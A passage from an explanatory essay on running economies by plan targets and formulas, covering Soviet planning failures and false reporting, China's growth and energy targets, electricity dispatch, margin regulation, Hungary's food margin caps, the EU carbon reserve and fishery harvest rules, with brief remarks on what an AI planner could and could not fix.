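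In both the Soviet Union and the United States, one goal came before everything else, and inspectors could count the results. The Soviet state also funded its factories by holding down consumption, and it kept taking grain from the countryside during the famine of the early 1930s. The American case is weaker evidence about running a whole economy on plan targets, because private firms kept trading for money and expected the controls to end with the war.

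According to Feygin, the Soviet leadership faced a harder problem after 1945, when a better educated and more urban population expected a reward for its sacrifices. Setting plan targets for prosperity is much harder than setting them for tank production.

### Material balances

Gosplan's basic tool was the material balance, a sheet for each product listing its sources on one side and its uses on the other. If mines and stocks could supply 110 million tonnes of coal and users needed 115 million, the planners had to find another 5 million or cut some users' allocations.

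Changing one sheet changed others. In the earlier example of an economy that makes only electricity and steel, households got 90 units of electricity when the power stations made 100 and the steelworks made 20. Suppose the planners want to give households 99. They raise electricity by 9, and steel by the 1.8 that the power stations will need. But making the extra steel uses 0.9 units of electricity, so households get only 98.1. To give them 99, the economy must make 110 units of electricity and 22 of steel, and finding those figures means accounting for every further round of extra electricity and steel.

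*Optimizing things in the USSR*, a review of the history by the data scientist Chris Said (2016), explains that Soviet planners working by hand usually stopped after one step of balancing. They also often balanced only the 10,000 or so most important products out of hundreds of thousands. Factories sometimes stood idle for months because they lacked an input that nobody had planned centrally. A modern computer would fix this, since 10,000 equations of this kind are now a small problem.

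Planners also grouped different products together. They counted steel tubes, for example, by the tonne in a few broad classes, so the totals balanced while particular types ran short. Factories preferred to make thick tubes because these filled a tonnage target more easily, so thin ones were always scarce. A computer could keep a separate balance for every type of tube, but this would help less if factories then met the targets with worse steel.

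Better mathematics brought modest gains where officials allowed its use. Economists applied Kantorovich's linear programming to the steel industry, where some 500 producers supplied 10,000 products to 60,000 customers. But Said reports that officials kept inefficient cement works open although the calculated plan included closing them, and that administrators gave the economists arbitrary values for each product to optimise. Kushnirsky (1982) recalls the same resistance in *Soviet Planning*. He led a team of economic modellers at a Gosplan institute in Ukraine for years, and Gosplan never put a model's results directly into a plan. Researchers could lose their jobs if Gosplan rejected their work.

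### Bonuses and the ratchet effect

A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, according to interviews with emigrants cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010). But exceeding the plan by a wide margin could be a mistake, because planners used each year's output to set the next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

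Suppose a factory can make 110 units a year and has a target of 100. The director gets a bonus of 30% of salary for meeting the target and another 1% for each extra unit. Each new target is 2% above the previous year's output, and targets never come down. If she makes all 110 units, she earns a bonus of 40%, but her next target is 112, which she can't reach, so she never earns a bonus again. If she makes only what the plan requires, she earns 30% a year for five years, until the target passes 110. Her bonuses then total 150% of a year's salary, almost four times as much, and the country loses about 30 units of output over the five years.

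Directors also hid spare capacity as insurance against late deliveries or a sudden increase in the plan. Harrison's cases include a textile factory with machines that were not in its plan and a cotton farm that raised its reported yields by growing on undeclared land. If planners had found these reserves, they would have ordered the directors to use them.

Gosplan knew about the problem and tried to solve it with a formula. From 1973, a firm could increase its bonus fund by accepting an annual target above the one in its five-year plan. Simplified to one target, the version Kushnirsky discusses is

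B = B₀ + kW(T − T₀)

B₀ is the bonus fund in the five-year plan, W is the wage bill and k is a fixed coefficient. T₀ is the growth rate in the five-year plan, and T is the rate the firm accepts for this year. If k is 0.5 and the wage bill is 1 million rubles, a firm that accepts 5% growth when its five-year plan requires 3% adds 10,000 rubles to its bonus fund.

The idea is sound if the firm trusts the planner not to use the higher figure against it later. Kushnirsky reports that the rates for meeting the same target varied substantially over time, so directors had little reason to trust the planner. An AI that learned from each year's results would have the same trouble earning trust, and might apply the ratchet more efficiently. The AI could avoid this problem by measuring capacity directly or by fixing targets for years ahead, but then the government would have to leave those targets alone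 even when it saw some firms meeting them easily.

### False reports

A director who missed the plan could falsely report that she had met it. Russians called the invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied summaries of 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 cases that Communist Party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the files give enough detail, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. The files probably overrepresent serious cases, and Harrison infers that there were vastly more small frauds that nobody pursued.

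Some directors simply counted the following month's output early. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on 31 August that it had met its August plan, which it finished on 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to do, but it reported success again. The minister then awarded it third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the reports were false and grumbled, which is probably how the story came out.

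Larger frauds needed the buyer's help, since buyers notice when goods don't arrive. In 1960 officials in Ovruch, in Ukraine, wrote receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that farms were to store until spring. The state buying office paid the farms 680,000 rubles. In spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms paid the office the agreed penalty, which was the retail price of 1.4 million rubles. Both sides had met their plans on paper, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and workers in the industrial east went without the potatoes.

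An AI planner that checked a seller's report against the buyer's would have found no discrepancy in Ovruch, where the two reports agreed and money had changed hands. Independent measurement would do better. A camera could have shown that many of the 36 apartment blocks that Chelyabinsk's leaders accepted as complete in 1960 had no floors or heating, and that some had no roof. But somebody would still have had to act on that evidence. The city's leaders had shared a million-ruble bonus the year before for meeting the construction plan, and the provincial party defended those responsible.

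Higher officials often had their own reasons to believe good news. In December 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. The party chief of Riazan province made spectacular promises, and Khrushchev praised him in public. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and officials counted some of the meat twice as it moved between provinces. The party chief shot himself, and the affair became a public scandal in January 1961.

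False reports can also distort a growth target when the amount of exaggeration changes from year to year. The economist Alec Nove argued that Soviet growth rates might be right even if the output figures were wrong, provided that managers cheated equally every year. If every report is 5% too high, the growth rate is still correct. But if the exaggeration rises from 5% to 8% in a year when output does not change, the statistics show growth of 2.9%. Harrison's party cases come in waves, with the highest peak in 1960, in the middle of the meat campaign, which suggests that managers cheated more when targets were more ambitious.

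### The Uzbek cotton affair

By the early 1980s, the Soviet state was paying each year for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of Uzbek cotton that did not exist, even though cotton was a simple product that could be weighed and should have been easy to plan. These figures come from earlier histories cited in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017). The fraud cost almost 4 billion rubles between 1976 and 1983. More than 20,000 people were officially involved in the investigations and purges that followed, and by January 1985 the party had replaced 40 of its 65 provincial secretaries in Uzbekistan.

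The investigation itself became an abuse of power. A deputy prosecutor general of the USSR accused its two leading investigators of extorting confessions, including by torture, and in 1990 the Uzbek supreme court considered the position of defendants who had had no choice but to obey their superiors. Cucciolla adds in *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017) that only part of the corruption concerned cotton. A planner that punishes false reports without checking who ordered them may punish the wrong people.

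The practice also outlived the Soviet Union. Kun.uz's *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan* (2018) quotes an anonymous worker at a collection point who had found bags of sand in the cotton for more than a week. The worker said that a manager had told staff the order came from the head of the district, and that when they complained, the administration told them to work quietly and not interfere.

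### The 1965 reform

Soviet leaders knew that output targets produced waste. *On Improving Industrial Management* (Kosygin 1965), the prime minister's reform plan, proposed to judge firms less by gross output and more by sales, profitability and quality. Gross output had included unfinished goods, so a factory could meet its plan by filling the yard with half-built machines. Under the reform, only goods that a customer had accepted would count.

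The reform changed a good deal on paper:

- Profitability became profit divided by the firm's capital, and firms began to pay the state a charge for the capital they used.
- Firms kept some of their profit in three funds, for investment, bonuses, and housing and other social spending.
- Planners stopped setting firms' production costs, staff numbers and labour productivity, but kept control of the total wage bill.
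- The government halved the list of products it assigned, to 615 in 1968.

Reformers hoped that a single number, profit, could replace many orders. A Soviet text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Economic Reform* argues that every success or failure in running a firm shows up at once in its profit. The argument is good when prices reflect what goods are worth and what they cost society to make. But Soviet officials set prices that were meant to cover costs and leave a profit for "every normally functioning enterprise", as another text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Liberman Reforms* puts it.

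A price based on cost can leave a producer worse off for saving, as with the bakery's more efficient oven. Under the reform, a saving could also reduce sales, which counted towards bonuses. Suppose a factory makes a pump from 60 rubles' worth of steel and 40 of labour and sells it at cost plus 10%, or 110 rubles. If a new design halves the steel, the price falls to 77, and the factory loses 33 rubles of sales and 3 of its 10 rubles of profit on each pump. If officials left the price of an existing pump unchanged for several years, the factory could keep the savings until the next revision. But for a new product, a high cost estimate brought a high price from the start.

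Kushnirsky writes that managers turned to products that used a lot of materials, energy and bought-in parts, because such products raised sales. They could beat the plan in rubles while making fewer goods than it required. Prices rose even though officials controlled them, and the average price of a machine tool increased by 42.5% between 1975 and 1980. When power companies were about to miss their sales plan at the end of the year, they pressed customers to use more electricity. This continued until the government dropped the sales target for electricity and gas in 1974–75.

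Customers had little recourse. Kushnirsky explains that a factory that refused poor goods or complained about late ones risked losing its supplier, which would make it miss its own plan. Sales were therefore a poor measure of demand. The reform had promised to replace the rationing of supplies with wholesale trade, but *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet assessment in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, found that supply organisations worked as before and that most factories paid their workers only small bonuses from the new fund.

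Profits also depended heavily on things managers didn't control. In the clothing industry, the most profitable firms were about four times as profitable as the least profitable. Some coal mines had no sales growth to reward, so officials complicated the formula by adding special accounting prices that guaranteed these mines a minimum bonus.

The reform reached some 41,000 of 49,000 industrial firms by the end of 1970, according to Bibliotekar.ru, but the party leadership's support for it had begun to weaken by 1966. Planners then took back the freedoms they had granted, usually in response to a real problem. They restored labour productivity targets in 1973 because firms were letting costs rise, and they added a target for the share of high-quality goods in 1976. When firms still failed to deliver what they had promised, planners subtracted the missing goods from the sales that counted towards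 bonuses. This cut bonus funds by 128 million rubles in 1979 but had little effect on deliveries. A resolution that year ended the use of sales as the main measure. By 1981 the number of centrally allocated products had returned to its pre-reform level of about 4,000.

Kushnirsky describes a cycle in which planners introduced an indicator as a remedy, discovered its faults over several years and replaced it with another. He writes that planners could not propose a change of principle, although some may have wanted to, so they switched indicators, believing the new one would have fewer faults.

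An AI that calculated good shadow prices could have corrected some of the distorted profits, but it would still have needed honest cost data for each product and customers who could refuse to buy. The reform is therefore weak evidence against using profit to guide firms, but strong evidence against combining a profit target with a margin rule based on the firm's own costs.

### Glushkov's network and Cybersyn

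The mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed to solve the planners' information problem with computers. *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024) describes his 1964 design, which would have linked a centre in Moscow, 200 regional centres and about 20,000 local terminals, exchanging data in real time over telephone lines. Malinovsky's admiring *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* gives 10,000 local centres. Glushkov expected the network, later known as OGAS, to take fifteen to twenty years and cost about 20 billion rubles. He told Kosygin it would be harder than the space and nuclear weapons programmes combined.

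Kosygin supported Glushkov, but the project needed a powerful state committee to run it. On 30 September 1970 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, refused to create one and approved only a research institute and a computing department within an existing committee. Glushkov later named the statistical office, Gosplan and the finance minister as his main opponents. The historian Benjamin Peters blames competition among self-interested institutions for the failure of Soviet networks generally, while Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* emphasises the cost.

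Both explanations are plausible, but the country was also short of the computers that better planning required. It had 1,470 in 1967, when the United States had more than 40,000. The ministry responsible for automation was supposed to receive an extra 68 million rubles for construction in 1969–70, but by September 1969 Gosplan had allocated it only 12 million. Bodrova and Kalinov also found that the minister had complained of shortages of magnetic tape and of paper for punched cards.

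Smaller systems did well. By the start of 1969 the country had 143 automated control systems, half of them for industrial processes, and the same minister reported that they paid for themselves in one and a half to two years. A national network might have prevented many of the shortages caused by stopping a calculation after one step. It would have sent records like the Ovruch potato receipts to Moscow faster, but it would not have corrected false figures in them.

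Chile's Project Cybersyn was a much smaller system with a different purpose. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed it for Salvador Allende's socialist government between 1971 and 1973. State-owned factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. It alerted the factory first to any it found, and higher officials were to be told only if the managers didn't solve the problem in time.

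Cybersyn never tested whether a computer could plan an economy. It didn't set prices, allocate inputs across the economy or control private firms. Its economic simulator never guided policy, and its control room was a prototype. The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and officials used it to find working trucks and send them where goods were needed. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Advocates can fairly cite it as a way to share information without overruling managers.

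### China's growth and energy targets

China offers a test of plan targets with better computers and with markets for most goods. Its government announces a national growth target every year, and provinces, cities and counties set their own. Xing Li and colleagues showed in *Target Setting in Tournaments* (2019) that the targets tend to rise at each level down, as local leaders compete to impress their superiors. The incentive is strong if growth brings promotion. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that it did for provincial leaders, but Victor Shih and colleagues (2012) found no such reward in the party's Central Committee rankings, where connections mattered more.

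Local officials padded the figures. For years the provinces' reported GDPs added up to more than the national total, and in January 2018 Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. National statisticians adjusted for such padding, but *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Wei Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses tax records to argue that they didn't adjust enough. It estimates that in the years before 2016, official growth was nearly two percentage points a year too high. That estimate is disputed. The national statistics office has since taken over calculating provincial GDP, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

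China's government added an energy target to its plan for 2006–2010, requiring energy use per unit of GDP to fall by 20%. Many local governments were behind as the 2010 deadline approached, so they cut off electricity to factories, and in some places to homes and traffic lights. Factories bought diesel generators to keep running, which contributed to a diesel shortage. The country reported a fall of 19.1%, but some of the last-minute savings came from factories switching from grid electricity to diesel power, which was dirtier and more expensive.

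This target is a ratio of energy use to GDP, so inflated GDP figures help to meet it. A province that overstates its GDP by 5% lowers its reported energy intensity by almost 5% without saving any energy, and also gets closer to its growth target.

China's power cuts of 2021 had two separate causes, pressure on provinces to reduce energy intensity and a shortage of coal. In August the central government warned nine provinces that their energy intensity had risen in the first half of the year, and several of them ordered factories to reduce production. Meanwhile coal had become scarce and expensive, but rules limited how far electricity prices could rise. Many power stations lost money on every unit they sold and had little reason to buy more coal. The coal shortage caused the worst cuts in the north-east, where homes lost power without warning. In October the government allowed electricity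 prices to rise further and pushed mines to produce more.

Better forecasts could have spread the factory cuts over the year and warned of the coal shortage. They wouldn't have made it profitable to burn expensive coal and sell the electricity at a low price, or stopped officials from leaving a five-year target to the last few months.

China has since loosened some of these targets and redesigned others. Its 2021–2025 plan was the first five-year plan without a numerical goal for average growth, but the government still set annual targets, such as about 5% for 2025. Under a scheme published in 2024, it is replacing controls on energy use with controls on carbon emissions, which should stop officials from rationing solar and wind power to save energy. From 2026 to 2030, the main target is emissions per unit of GDP, and a limit on total emissions is secondary. Once emissions have peaked, the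 limit on the total becomes the main target. Until then, a province can still look cleaner by reporting more GDP.

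## Sectors already run by formula in market economies

Governments in market economies also use formulas to run or restrain particular industries, usually with better data than Gosplan had. These cases are good evidence of how firms respond to a formula when they can hire lawyers and sell to willing customers, but weaker evidence of how a whole economy run by formula would behave.

### Electricity dispatch

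The software that runs an American power grid is probably the nearest thing to a central planner in a market economy. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It owns no power stations, but it tells more than a thousand generators how much to produce. Generators need this coordination because supply must match demand from moment to moment. Power also spreads over every available line, so each plant's output affects how much transmission capacity the others can use.

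*Energy and Ancillary Service Co-Optimization Formulation* (Patel and Marcino, 2022) sets out the problem that PJM's program solves. The program minimises the total cost of meeting demand, including the cost of keeping some plants in reserve. Supply must equal forecast demand plus losses in the wires. No line may carry more than its limit, and no plant can exceed its capacity or change output faster than its equipment allows.

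Suppose a plant in the countryside can make up to 800 megawatts and offers power at $20 a megawatt-hour, while a plant in the city can make up to 400 and offers it at $50. The countryside uses 100 megawatts and the city uses 500. The line between them can carry 400. Ignoring losses, one dispatch goes like this:

1. The owners send PJM their offers, and PJM forecasts total demand of 600 megawatts.
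2. The cheapest plan would run only the countryside plant. It would cost $12,000 an hour, but it would push 500 megawatts down a line that can carry 400.
3. The program therefore runs the countryside plant at 500 megawatts and the city plant at 100, which costs $15,000 an hour.
4. It works out a price for each place. One more megawatt-hour would cost $20 in the countryside. In the city it would cost $50, because the line is full.
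5. PJM sends each plant its instructions and repeats the calculation about every five minutes.

The real program handles thousands of places and all the line limits together. The general formula for the price at a place i is

local price(i) = energy price − loss price(i) + congestion price(i)

All three parts come from shadow prices. In the example, one more megawatt of line capacity would save $30 an hour by replacing $50 power with $20 power. The city's price is the $20 energy price plus $30 for congestion. A high local price also shows investors where a new line or power station would be most useful.

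PJM plans with both quantities and prices. It gives each plant an output target and pays it the local price, so owners normally have no reason to disobey. Lumpy costs still cause problems, as they did in theory. If a plant is expensive to start and the local price doesn't cover that cost, PJM makes up the difference with a separate payment.

The program also needs an instruction for cases in which no plan satisfies every constraint. Suppose the city plant is running at 60 megawatts and can add only 6 a minute, so in five minutes it reaches 90, which is 10 short. This is a small version of the sixth-year conflict between growth and the emissions cap. PJM handles it with a penalty set in advance, normally $2,000 for each megawatt-hour over a line's limit. The program lets the line carry 410 megawatts for a few minutes, and the price in the city jumps to $2,020. PJM and its members propose rule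 changes, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves or rejects. RTO Insider's *security constrained economic dispatch (SCED)* lists the commission's approval of changes to these penalty rules.

Firms adapted by changing their offers. The owner of the city plant could ask for $900 rather than $50, and the program would still have to use the plant's 100 megawatts. When a few owners control the plants that could relieve a full line, PJM can replace their offers with their documented costs plus up to 10%. Other schemes are harder to stop. In 2013 the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle federal allegations about its bidding in California and the Midwest. According to the regulator, its offers led the grid operators' software to schedule plants that lost money at market prices, and JPMorgan then collected extra payments meant to cover those losses.

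In *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (2022), Steve Cicala compared areas that joined markets like PJM's between 1999 and 2012 with areas that had not yet joined. The markets lowered the cost of generating power by about 5%, partly because neighbouring areas traded more. But the utilities they replaced had also planned centrally, each for its own territory. The study therefore supports central optimisation over a wide area using figures supplied by competing owners. It does not support central planning in general.

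The program's scope is also narrow. It doesn't determine which power stations get built. PJM leaves that largely to investors and a separate capacity auction, whose prices politicians have pushed PJM to cap. The program accounts for carbon damage only if a state makes plants buy permits, because owners then add the permit cost to their offers. And it uses costs that people have already discovered, so it does little to answer Kiesling's objection in Knowledge Problem.

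### Why a percentage margin rewards higher costs

PJM's fallback of cost plus 10% is a margin rule, and it works for power stations largely because PJM can check what fuel they burn and what that fuel costs. In most industries, costs are harder to check. A firm allowed a 10% markup earns 10 per unit on a cost of 100 and 12 on a cost of 120. The higher cost raises its price from 110 to 132, but its total profit still goes up if it loses less than a sixth of its sales. A firm with strong competitors would probably lose more than that, but a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go would not, and governments most want to restrain firms of the second kind.

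Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson made a related argument about utilities in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). American regulators traditionally let a utility recover its running costs and earn a fixed return on the equipment it owns. If that return is higher than what the utility has to pay its investors, the utility gains by owning more equipment, even if a cheaper design would do the job.

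Suppose investors require 7% a year, the regulator permits 10%, and a utility can choose between two designs for the same power station. Leaving out wear and tear, the annual figures in millions of dollars are:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment owned | 200 | 100 |
| Running costs | 10 | 15 |
| True cost, with capital at 7% | 24 | 22 |
| Customers' bill, with capital at 10% | 30 | 25 |
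| Profit beyond what investors require | 6 | 3 |

Design B is cheaper to society by $2 million a year and cheaper to customers by $5 million, but the utility prefers A.

Early attempts to find this effect in real utilities gave mixed results. Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2015) found better evidence by comparing power plants in states that ended this kind of regulation with similar plants elsewhere. The deregulated plants paid about 12% less for coal and tended to cut sulphur pollution in ways that needed less capital. The choice of equipment fits Averch and Johnson, but the coal result suggests that managers simply bargain less hard when customers pay the bill.

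In 1984, British regulators began using another formula, which let British Telecom raise its prices by no more than inflation minus a percentage fixed for several years. A company under this rule keeps whatever it saves until the next review, so the bakery that cut its costs from $100 to $90 would keep the whole $10 until then. The review brings back the ratchet effect, since large savings can lead to a lower price next time. A company can also save money by letting its service get worse, so regulators have had to add quality targets.

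### The American rule on insurers' spending

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 applied a margin rule to American health insurers. Since 2011 they have had to spend at least 80% of premiums (85% for large employers' plans) on medical care and improving its quality, and refund any shortfall. Congress set the percentages, and the federal health department defines what counts as care.

An insurer that collects $1,000 in premiums and pays $750 in claims has $250 left for other costs and profit. Under a rule that it must spend at least 80% of premiums on claims or refund the difference, it owes customers $50 and keeps $200. If it lets claims rise to $800, it owes no refund and still keeps $200, so it gains nothing from the effort of bargaining the hospital down to $750. If claims later reach $880, it can charge $1,100 and keep $220.

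Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, tested this using how far below the threshold insurers were when the rule was introduced. Claims rose almost one for one with that distance, by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market. An earlier version, *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (2017), reports that premiums did not change. General medical inflation can't easily explain the pattern, because the rule gave insurers that already met the threshold no such reason to spend more.

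Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase in claims probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. The rest may have gone to hospitals as higher prices, and the study does not show whether people were better off overall. The rule raised the share of premiums spent on care but did not make insurance cheaper.

Zhao reports that the average share spent on care in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016, but much of that rise probably had causes other than the rule. From 2014 insurers also had to accept customers who were already ill, and many set their premiums too low.

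Federal examiners found that some insurers had also counted doctors' bonuses unrelated to the quality of care as medical spending, which reduced the refunds they owed. The government tightened the rule in 2022. An insurer that owns clinics can also raise its reported spending by paying them more, which keeps the profit within the group.

### Hungary's cap on food margins

Hungary capped shops' margins directly. From 17 March 2025, large food retailers could add no more than 10% to the purchase price of 30 basic products, including chicken, milk, sugar and eggs. If a shop's average margin on a product in January had been below 10%, it could not exceed that lower margin. This put shops that had kept their margins low at a disadvantage, since a shop that had been adding 3% to the price of sugar could not add more, while a rival that had been adding over 10% could still add 10%.

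The government wrote rules to prevent evasion, as Portfolio's *Details of the retail store margin freeze revealed* (2025) describes. Shops had to keep selling at least their average daily volume from 2024, so they couldn't stop stocking cheap milk. They also couldn't increase the share of their own brands, whose purchase prices are easier to manipulate. Inspectors could fine a shop 5 million forints (roughly $14,000) per product category for breaking the margin limit, and could do so several times a day.

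The listed products got cheaper. A state secretary told critics that 854 of nearly 1,000 products had fallen in price, by an average of 20.2%, according to XpatLoop's *Retailers Association in Hungary Called Out for 'Taking Side of Multinationals'* (2025). The retailers' association wanted the cap abolished but accepted that it had lowered these prices.

Hungary's central bank examined the accounts of four of the six largest foreign shop chains in its *Inflation Report* (MNB, 2026). Surprisingly, their combined margin on everything they sold was 31.0% of revenue in 2025, within the previous five years' range of 30.9% to 31.8%. Margins rose at two chains and fell at the other two. Together the four lost money, but less than in 2024.

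The central bank found little sign that shops compensated over the longer run by charging more for products outside the cap, though newspapers reported some steep rises in the first week. After the initial drop, capped and uncapped products rose and fell in price at similar rates. The bank thinks the chains mainly got better terms from suppliers of uncapped products, reduced other costs and became more efficient. This fits their incentives, because a shop that negotiates a lower price for uncapped biscuits can keep the saving, whereas with capped milk it has to pass the saving on and its permitted profit shrinks too.

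Suppliers therefore paid for part of the policy, although cheaper raw materials and a stronger forint probably offset much of their loss. The cap also exposed their prices to competitors. If a chicken costs 1,155 forints in the shop, anyone can take off the 5% sales tax and the 10% margin and see that the farm got about 1,000. Trade Magazin's *Hungarian food producers may be in serious danger* quotes the owner of a large poultry company complaining that the government had "practically stripped everyone naked".

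Small shops were exempt but had to compete with the lower prices. Trade Magazin's *The National Trade Association has developed proposals* reports that, according to the retailers' association, 18% of smaller retailers planned to close at least one store. The association has a stake in the issue, and the figure measures plans rather than actual closures.

The government first planned to end the cap on 31 May 2025, but it repeatedly extended it and added a 15% cap on products such as toiletries. A new parliament then wrote both caps into ordinary law in 2026. In July the European Commission took Hungary to the EU's top court. *Three Recent Developments Shaping Hungary’s Competition and State Aid Framework*, by lawyers at CMS, summarises the Commission's case that the caps discriminate against foreign chains and ignore the cost of staff, property and taxes. The second complaint is understandable,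 because chains normally need a margin of about 31% to cover those costs.

In November 2026, with food prices falling, Hungary's parliament voted by 135 to 49 to abolish the caps on retail markups. *Hungary Scraps Retail Markup Caps and Mandatory Chamber Dues* (Budapest Business Journal, 2026) reports that the finance minister said the caps distorted the market. They ended on 8 December, according to the Journal. In June, the central bank had estimated that the caps had initially lowered inflation by 1.4 percentage points and that ending them would reverse about a quarter of that. If that is right, the caps produced a mostly one-off reduction in prices, and keeping them for years would have achieved much less.

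### The EU's adjustable carbon cap

A factory under a resource cap gains nothing by burning extra coal. The European Union's emissions trading system, for example, requires power stations, factories and airlines to hand over one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The number of new permits shrinks every year. Firms can trade permits or save them for later.

After the financial crisis, factories produced less and emitted less, so unused permits piled up. They cost well under €10 a tonne in 2015, too little to change many investment decisions. The EU responded with a Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019 and changes the supply of permits by formula. Each year the European Commission counts the surplus, meaning permits that firms have saved and not yet used. The formula then determines what happens to the next twelve months of auctions:

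| Surplus (millions) | Effect on auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 | Withhold 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 | Withhold everything above 833 |
| 400 to 833 | No change |
| Below 400 | Release 100 from the reserve |

The Commission puts the withheld permits into the reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled any permits in it above 400 million. The surplus for 2024 was 1,148 million permits, and 24% of that is 275.5 million, the amount the European Commission (2026) gives for the following year. The surplus for 2025 was 1,023 million, which fell into the second band for the first time, so the Commission is withholding about 190 million from September 2026.

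The EU's member governments and the European Parliament set these numbers and have revised them more than once. On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. Semenova (2026), in *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve*, reported that the change had not taken effect when the new surplus figure came out.

Permit prices rose after the EU strengthened the reserve in 2018, and briefly passed €100 in February 2023, but tighter climate targets and an energy crisis also pushed them up. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories covered by the market were about half their 2005 level, partly because of subsidies for renewable energy and the decline of heavy industry. In a 2020 study, Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the market itself cut total EU emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016, before the reserve began operating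 and while permits were mostly cheap.

Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) reports that about 270 million permits were cancelled on 1 January 2026 alone, compared with emissions under the scheme of 1,139 million tonnes in all of 2025. Without the reserve, firms could eventually have used those permits.

But under the formula, a climate policy can raise total emissions if governments announce it early and carry it out later, as Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) showed in *An endogenous emissions cap*.

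Suppose governments announce that coal plants will close in ten years. Firms realise that permits will be less scarce then, so they have less reason to save them and today's price falls. They use 50 million more permits now, so the surplus is 973 million rather than 1,023 million. The Commission then withholds 140 million instead of 190 million. Firms have emitted an extra 50 million tonnes, yet they have as many permits left for later as they would have had without the announcement, because the Commission withheld 50 million fewer. When the coal plants close, other firms can use the permits the plants no longer need. Total emissions are therefore 50 million tonnes higher.

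If governments close the plants immediately, firms use 50 million fewer permits, the surplus rises to 1,073 million, and the formula requires the Commission to withhold 50 million more. Once the Commission cancels those permits, nobody can emit the tonnes they covered. A fall in the permit price would offset some of this reduction, but total emissions would still fall.

These figures use the middle band of the formula, where each permit added to the surplus leads to one more being withdrawn. In the top band, it leads to only 0.24 more being withdrawn in the first year, so the effect builds up more slowly. An earlier version of the paper, *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Produce a Green Paradox* (2020), proves that in any carbon market that adjusts its supply based on a quantity like this surplus, some policy that reduces demand for permits will increase total emissions.

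This means that the formula uses a poor signal, not that the reserve has raised emissions overall, since it has cancelled a great many permits. A large surplus can mean that permits are too plentiful, or that firms expect them to be scarce and are saving up. The Commission should withhold permits in the first case but leave supply alone in the second. Economic Policy's *Green Deal policies could raise emissions* describes Gerlagh and colleagues' proposal to separate the aim of keeping enough permits in circulation from the aim of keeping the price stable. Ending cancellation would also remove most of the side effect, because withheld permits would eventually return to the market, but the reserve would then only delay emissions.

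### Fishing by harvest rule

Fisheries scientists also adjust a cap by formula, but they base it on the number of fish. A harvest rule turns an estimate of the stock into a permitted catch. A common version allows a fixed share f of the stock B when the stock is above a safe level S, and a smaller share when it is below:

catch = f × B if B ≥ S

catch = f × (B / S) × B if B < S

If f is 20% and S is 100,000 tonnes, boats may take 20% of a stock of 150,000 tonnes, or 30,000 tonnes. If the stock falls to 50,000 tonnes, half of S, the share drops to 10% and boats may take only 5,000 tonnes. The stock has fallen by two-thirds and the catch by five-sixths, which gives the fish a chance to recover.

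Southern bluefin tuna shows how such a rule can work. By about 2010 the stock was down to roughly 5% of its size before fishing began. In 2011 the countries that fish for it adopted a formula based on catch rates and surveys of young fish. Scientists had tested candidate formulas in simulations, including ones in which the stock recovered more slowly than expected. The formula sets catch limits for three years at a time and can change them by no more than 3,000 tonnes. By 2020 scientists estimated the stock at about 20% of its original size, and the limit had risen from about 9,400 tonnes to 17,600.

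The formula was probably not the only cause. In 2006 the same countries had found that Japanese boats had apparently caught far more than they reported, perhaps over 100,000 tonnes more across two decades. They halved Japan's quota and later introduced documents that track each fish from the boat to the market. A harvest rule would have done little good while so much of the catch went unreported.

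Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020) found that fish stocks supplying about half of the world's reported catch were growing on average, and that they did best where management was most intensive. In regions with weaker management, boats took about three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were about half as abundant. Countries with strong fisheries management also tend to be richer and have better data, so the comparison can't show how much the formulas contributed.

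A sensible rule can fail if its inputs are measured badly. In the 1980s Canada aimed to take about 20% of the cod off Newfoundland each year. Its scientists relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups and the boats were good at finding them. Boats were actually taking much more than 20%. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

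A formula can fail for political reasons even when the fish count is good. For years the countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic accepted the total catch that scientists advised but couldn't agree on how to divide it. Each set its own quota, and together these quotas exceeded the total. In 2025 scientists advised cutting the catch by 70%.

A harvest rule has a major advantage over the EU's permit reserve because expected quotas don't affect how fish breed, whereas firms change how many permits they save as soon as they expect a new policy.

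### When a formula works

The cases differ most in what officials measure and in how firms can get round the rule.

| Formula | What officials measure | Main way round it | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
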